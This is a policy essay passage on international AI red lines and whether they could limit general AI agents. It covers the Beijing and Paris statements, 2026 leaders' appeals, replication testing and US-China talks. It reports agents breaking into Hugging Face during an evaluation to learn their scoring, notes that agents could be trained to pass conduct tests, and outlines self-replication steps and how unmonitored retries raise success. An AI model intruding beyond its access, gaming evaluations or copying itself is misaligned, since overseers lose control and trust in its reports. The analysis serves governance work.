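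Excluded countries might agree to let inspectors in in exchange for good AI services, and the enforcers would then need agents in fewer places. Some governments already want a system that includes them. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that in September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union suggested that the UN consider a body to set standards and verify compliance, but that neither the United States nor China signed. India, which didn't sign either, has argued that AI governance must not make the current gap between countries permanent.

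Access to services is poor compensation if the supplier can withdraw it during a dispute. Helberg warned in a speech published by the Hudson Institute that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash", and governments outside Pax Silica could say the same about American AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee's plan to spread nuclear plants among several countries offers a partial solution. The agents could stay in one or two guarded places while data centers in many countries ran the services, so no single government could cut everyone off. But each host country would then have most of what it needed to build an agent.

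## Do international red lines lead towards limits on agents?

Governments that can't agree on who may hold general agents might still agree on things that no AI system should ever do. A red line is a specific AI behavior or use that an agreement forbids outright. A red line on use restricts people, for example by forbidding them to design biological weapons with AI. The encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* explains that a red line on behavior covers what a system must never do, even if somebody asks it to.

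An international rule that no AI system may copy itself without a person's approval would still let companies build general agents. A company could give an agent a standing goal and let it run a dozen businesses for years. The company would break the rule only if the agent copied itself without approval, and by then the copy might be on a computer that nobody can find. A ban on building general agents would have stopped the company before it started. But the rule about copying should be much easier to negotiate, because hardly anyone profits from an agent that multiplies without permission.

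### What the scientists wrote in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced an early list of red lines for agents in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* holds that AI must not have the ability to replicate or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The limit covers exact copies and new systems that are at least about as capable. The statement also says that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Other red lines concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and systems that deceive their creators.

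Unlike the red line on power, which covers conduct, the red line on copying covers ability, so a developer could violate it with an agent that had never copied anything. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes the statement as a call to prohibit the *development* of such systems. On that reading, the scientists had already proposed a ban on building some general agents.

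The ban would be broad. A strong coding model with a cloud password can rent a computer and start a program there, and if it can read its own weights, that program can be a copy of itself. An agent built from a published model could download the weights instead. Taken literally, the Beijing line would therefore forbid publishing any model capable enough to copy itself this way.

The words "and assistance" matter to the limit on self-improvement. People supervised the AI research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, so that work probably did not cross the line. If OpenAI gets the automated researcher it wants by 2028, a person might approve each new model without helping to build it. That would cross the Beijing line, but an agreement that required only approval would allow it.

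### From a forbidden behavior to a limit on building

A red line that only forbids certain conduct can still become a limit on what developers may build. Governments first forbid the behavior. They then require developers to test for it, and to halt training or withdraw the system if the test gives a specified result. Finally, they can reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer has to show that a system won't cross the line before building or releasing it. Any system whose developer can't show this is then illegal, even if it would never have misbehaved.

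IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* takes this last step. It would require frontier developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy won't cross lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could eventually set standards for checking how each country applied the rule. Countries might enforce it on one another by letting only compliant companies into their markets.

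The burden would be much lighter for services than for agents. A translation service with no passwords and no network access has nowhere to copy itself, and an inspector can confirm that from its permissions. The developer of a general agent with a cloud account and a standing goal would have to show that it will never choose to copy itself, in situations nobody has listed in advance. Governments could thus restrict agents without agreeing on how to define "agent", which legislators have found very difficult.

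Testing alone can hardly meet such a burden. If an agent has a chance r of crossing the line in any one run, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is

(1 − r)^n

If an agent never crosses a red line in n test runs, a developer can be 95% confident only that it crosses the line in less than about 3/n of runs. After a thousand clean runs, that limit is about three in a thousand, so if customers gave the agent a million tasks, it could still cross the line almost 3,000 times. Even this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. The developer would need other evidence, such as a proof about the design or strict limits on what the agent can reach, and those limits would make it more like a service.

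Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts this consequence. In September 2025 he told reporters that companies can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge Today. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Russell compared the companies to the developers of nuclear power.

A rule that requires tests only before *release* would not have covered the worst accident of 2026, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes an October open letter in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries addressed this problem. They want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and they want an international body to set containment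 standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signers, has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. He may be right, but engineering failures are also a good reason to have containment standards.

### Testing for replication

Britain's AISI published replication tests called RepliBench in April 2025. They divide replication into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. AISI wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity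 checks and to keep copies running for long. AISI concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, AISI reported success rates above 60% for two leading models, compared with 5% for models from 2023. AISI still thought an attempt would probably fail in real conditions. Both sets of results predate the leading models of late 2026, which can complete much longer tasks.

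A 60% success rate is less alarming than it sounds, but only if someone is monitoring the agent. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, it completes all four about 13% of the time. If nobody notices its failures and it can try ten times, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 75%. The number of attempts an agent gets before someone stops it may therefore matter as much as its score.

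Replication is convenient to test because an inspector can check whether a second copy is running without needing to know why the agent made it. However, the tests measure whether a model can copy itself when instructed, and a model that passes every part may never try to do so unprompted. A stop rule based on ability would halt the project anyway, while one based on conduct would apply only if the model made such an attempt.

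### Why power-seeking is harder to test

The first difficulty is how to apply the word "unduly". The online shop's agent in the earlier example might rent more servers, ask for a larger budget and sign up suppliers who come to depend on it, as a good human manager would. An inspector who saw each step would have to decide when normal business had become a bid for power, even though there might be no single step that was wrong by itself.

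Power also takes time to build up. A one-day test can show whether an agent takes a password left lying around, but it can't easily show whether the agent would make itself indispensable to a company over two years. A laboratory can't safely give the agent a real company to find out.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that an agent's behavior can be hard to classify even after the event. The agents gained access to another company's computers but, on METR's reading, did so mainly to learn how they were being scored. Governments could disagree about whether this was power-seeking or cheating on a test, but they would have to agree that it was an unauthorized intrusion.

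A workable rule would probably replace the term "power" with things an inspector can check. It could forbid an agent from obtaining passwords, money or computing resources beyond a list that a named person has approved, or from changing the controls that limit it. Such a rule would miss influence gained by persuasion. But it would impose on agents much the same limits that make a system a service, so the line on power, though the vaguest of the Beijing lines, could restrict agents more than the line on replication does.

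### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The organizers didn't center the text on human extinction because they believed that would have kept most of the heads of state from signing. They also didn't choose any particular red lines, although they suggested autonomous replication as one possibility.

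By late November 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, but they had started to discuss the parts it would need, largely because of warnings from inside the laboratories.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, put the chance above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the fullest proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI listed its three steps as outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to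 match it. Evaluators would help detect a dangerous agent, but they wouldn't by themselves slow development.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling other leaders. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). On September 21, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint appeal during the UN General Assembly.

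### What the leaders asked for

The text and names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
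3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The original list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call isn't binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

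The third request comes closest to a limit on agents. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the leaders ask only that states meet when a model crosses a threshold. If the threshold were a replication score, the states could order a pause or just issue a statement. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement will take years to negotiate while companies carry on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that Europe and the United States could prosecute developers under existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and threaten executives with prison. His proposal would be quicker and would work well against large Western companies,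 but it would do little about a laboratory in a country that doesn't want to prosecute.

The United Nations has no such institution yet, but it has a scientific panel. In June 2026, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. It released its first thematic brief, on loss of control, on the day of the leaders' appeal. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the appeal, and invited frontier laboratories to work with the panel (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). The panel supplies evidence but can't order anyone to stop. All 193 member states took part in the first UN dialogue on AI, in Geneva in July. The second is scheduled for May 2027, after the Global Call's deadline (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

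### The Paris Call

France produced a more detailed text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, on November 9. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the governments of France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting.

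ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the main commitments. Evaluations will cover misuse and loss of control, and the signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. They will also strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Developers will build in ways to interrupt their models and will let qualified outsiders evaluate them.

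BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong, but without a rule about when to interrupt a model, a company can decide for itself what counts as going wrong and keep its agent running. CeSIA, a French group that helped organize the Global Call, says the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories begin by calling for advanced AI that is "widely available to all", and governments introducing a ban would be unlikely to begin that way.

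The table compares the two appeals with what Washington and Beijing have agreed.

| Agreement | Forbidden agent behavior | Testing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None named, but AI must stay under human control | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | States meet when a model crosses a threshold |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None among the reported commitments | By outside experts, including for loss of control | Developers build in ways to interrupt their models |
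| US–China talks, September to November 2026 | None, apart from an unwritten understanding on military decisions | None | None, but a planned channel for urgent incidents |

The scientists in Beijing named forbidden behaviors but had no power to inspect anyone. The governments that signed the 2026 appeals are arranging inspections without saying what result would count as a failure.

### Washington and Beijing

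Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Officials had not yet settled the details when the two met again in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Such a channel would be useful in an accident like the one in July. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing could have spent a week wondering whether the United States had attacked it, until OpenAI recognized the agents as its own.

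To use the channel, both governments need some idea of what counts as an incident. If they wrote a list that included an agent copying itself without approval, they would have named a forbidden behavior together, even if neither had promised to prevent it. This seems to me the most realistic way for a red line to enter relations between the two countries, because they wouldn't have to create a new institution or admit inspectors.

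China and the United States have taken public positions that are far apart. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the English version of the Chinese state agency's report, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the same summit that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and wouldn't allow it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The United States was already rejecting attempts to regulate AI through international bodies in 2025, when Xi proposed a world AI organization, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

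Washington is one obstacle, and China's support for open-source AI is another. Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS, a group of large developing economies. If governments adopted the Beijing red line on copying as the scientists wrote it, they would have to stop companies from publishing the weights of models that could replicate. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Xi's phrase about human control commits him to much less than the scientists' red line would.

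Trump's position also doesn't rule out all cooperation. CNA reports that in October his administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AISI early access to models for safety testing. This helps inspection, but it also shows that foreign testers see the leading models only as long as Washington permits it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain wants to put AI at the forefront of the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027.

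### A path to limits, or a license for agents?

Supporters of red lines can argue that people have to learn how to inspect AI before they can enforce anything harder. Evaluators would gain access and experience, laboratories would get used to reporting accidents, and officials would agree on what replication means. If a frightening accident then made governments willing to limit agents, they would already have the tests and the staff. This argument is persuasive because governments may not stay willing for long, and a government that has never inspected a laboratory can't set up a competent inspectorate in a month.

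However, a red line might legitimize every agent that stays just inside it. A general agent that passed a replication test could be sold as internationally approved, even though the test covered only one way it could do harm. The red line on copying also allows copies that a human approves, and approval can take very little effort. If a manager clicks a button to start 10,000 copies, no agent has copied itself, but the security services have as many agents to contain as if one had.

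Approval could even increase the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents which pass the test are half as likely to go rogue, but customers use three times as many of them because they are certified. The expected number of rogue agents then rises by 50%. The test reduces the overall danger only if it lowers the danger from each agent by a larger factor than it raises the number of agents.

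I doubt that certification would add many ordinary commercial agents, since companies already buy them without a certificate. The worry is more serious for the most capable agents, which governments, insurers and cautious customers might refuse without one. It is also more serious when a red line covers conduct rather than ability, because a developer can satisfy a rule about conduct by training an agent to behave well in the test. Under a rule about the ability to replicate, the developer has to build an agent that can't replicate at all, perhaps because the agent never has access to its own weights or to a cloud account.

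Red lines would therefore lead towards limits on agents if governments defined them by what a system is able to do, made developers prove compliance before training or internal use, and decided in advance which result would stop a project. The scientists' two statements include the first two conditions. The two appeals of 2026 include none of the three in full, and the governments of the two countries with the leading laboratories have signed neither.
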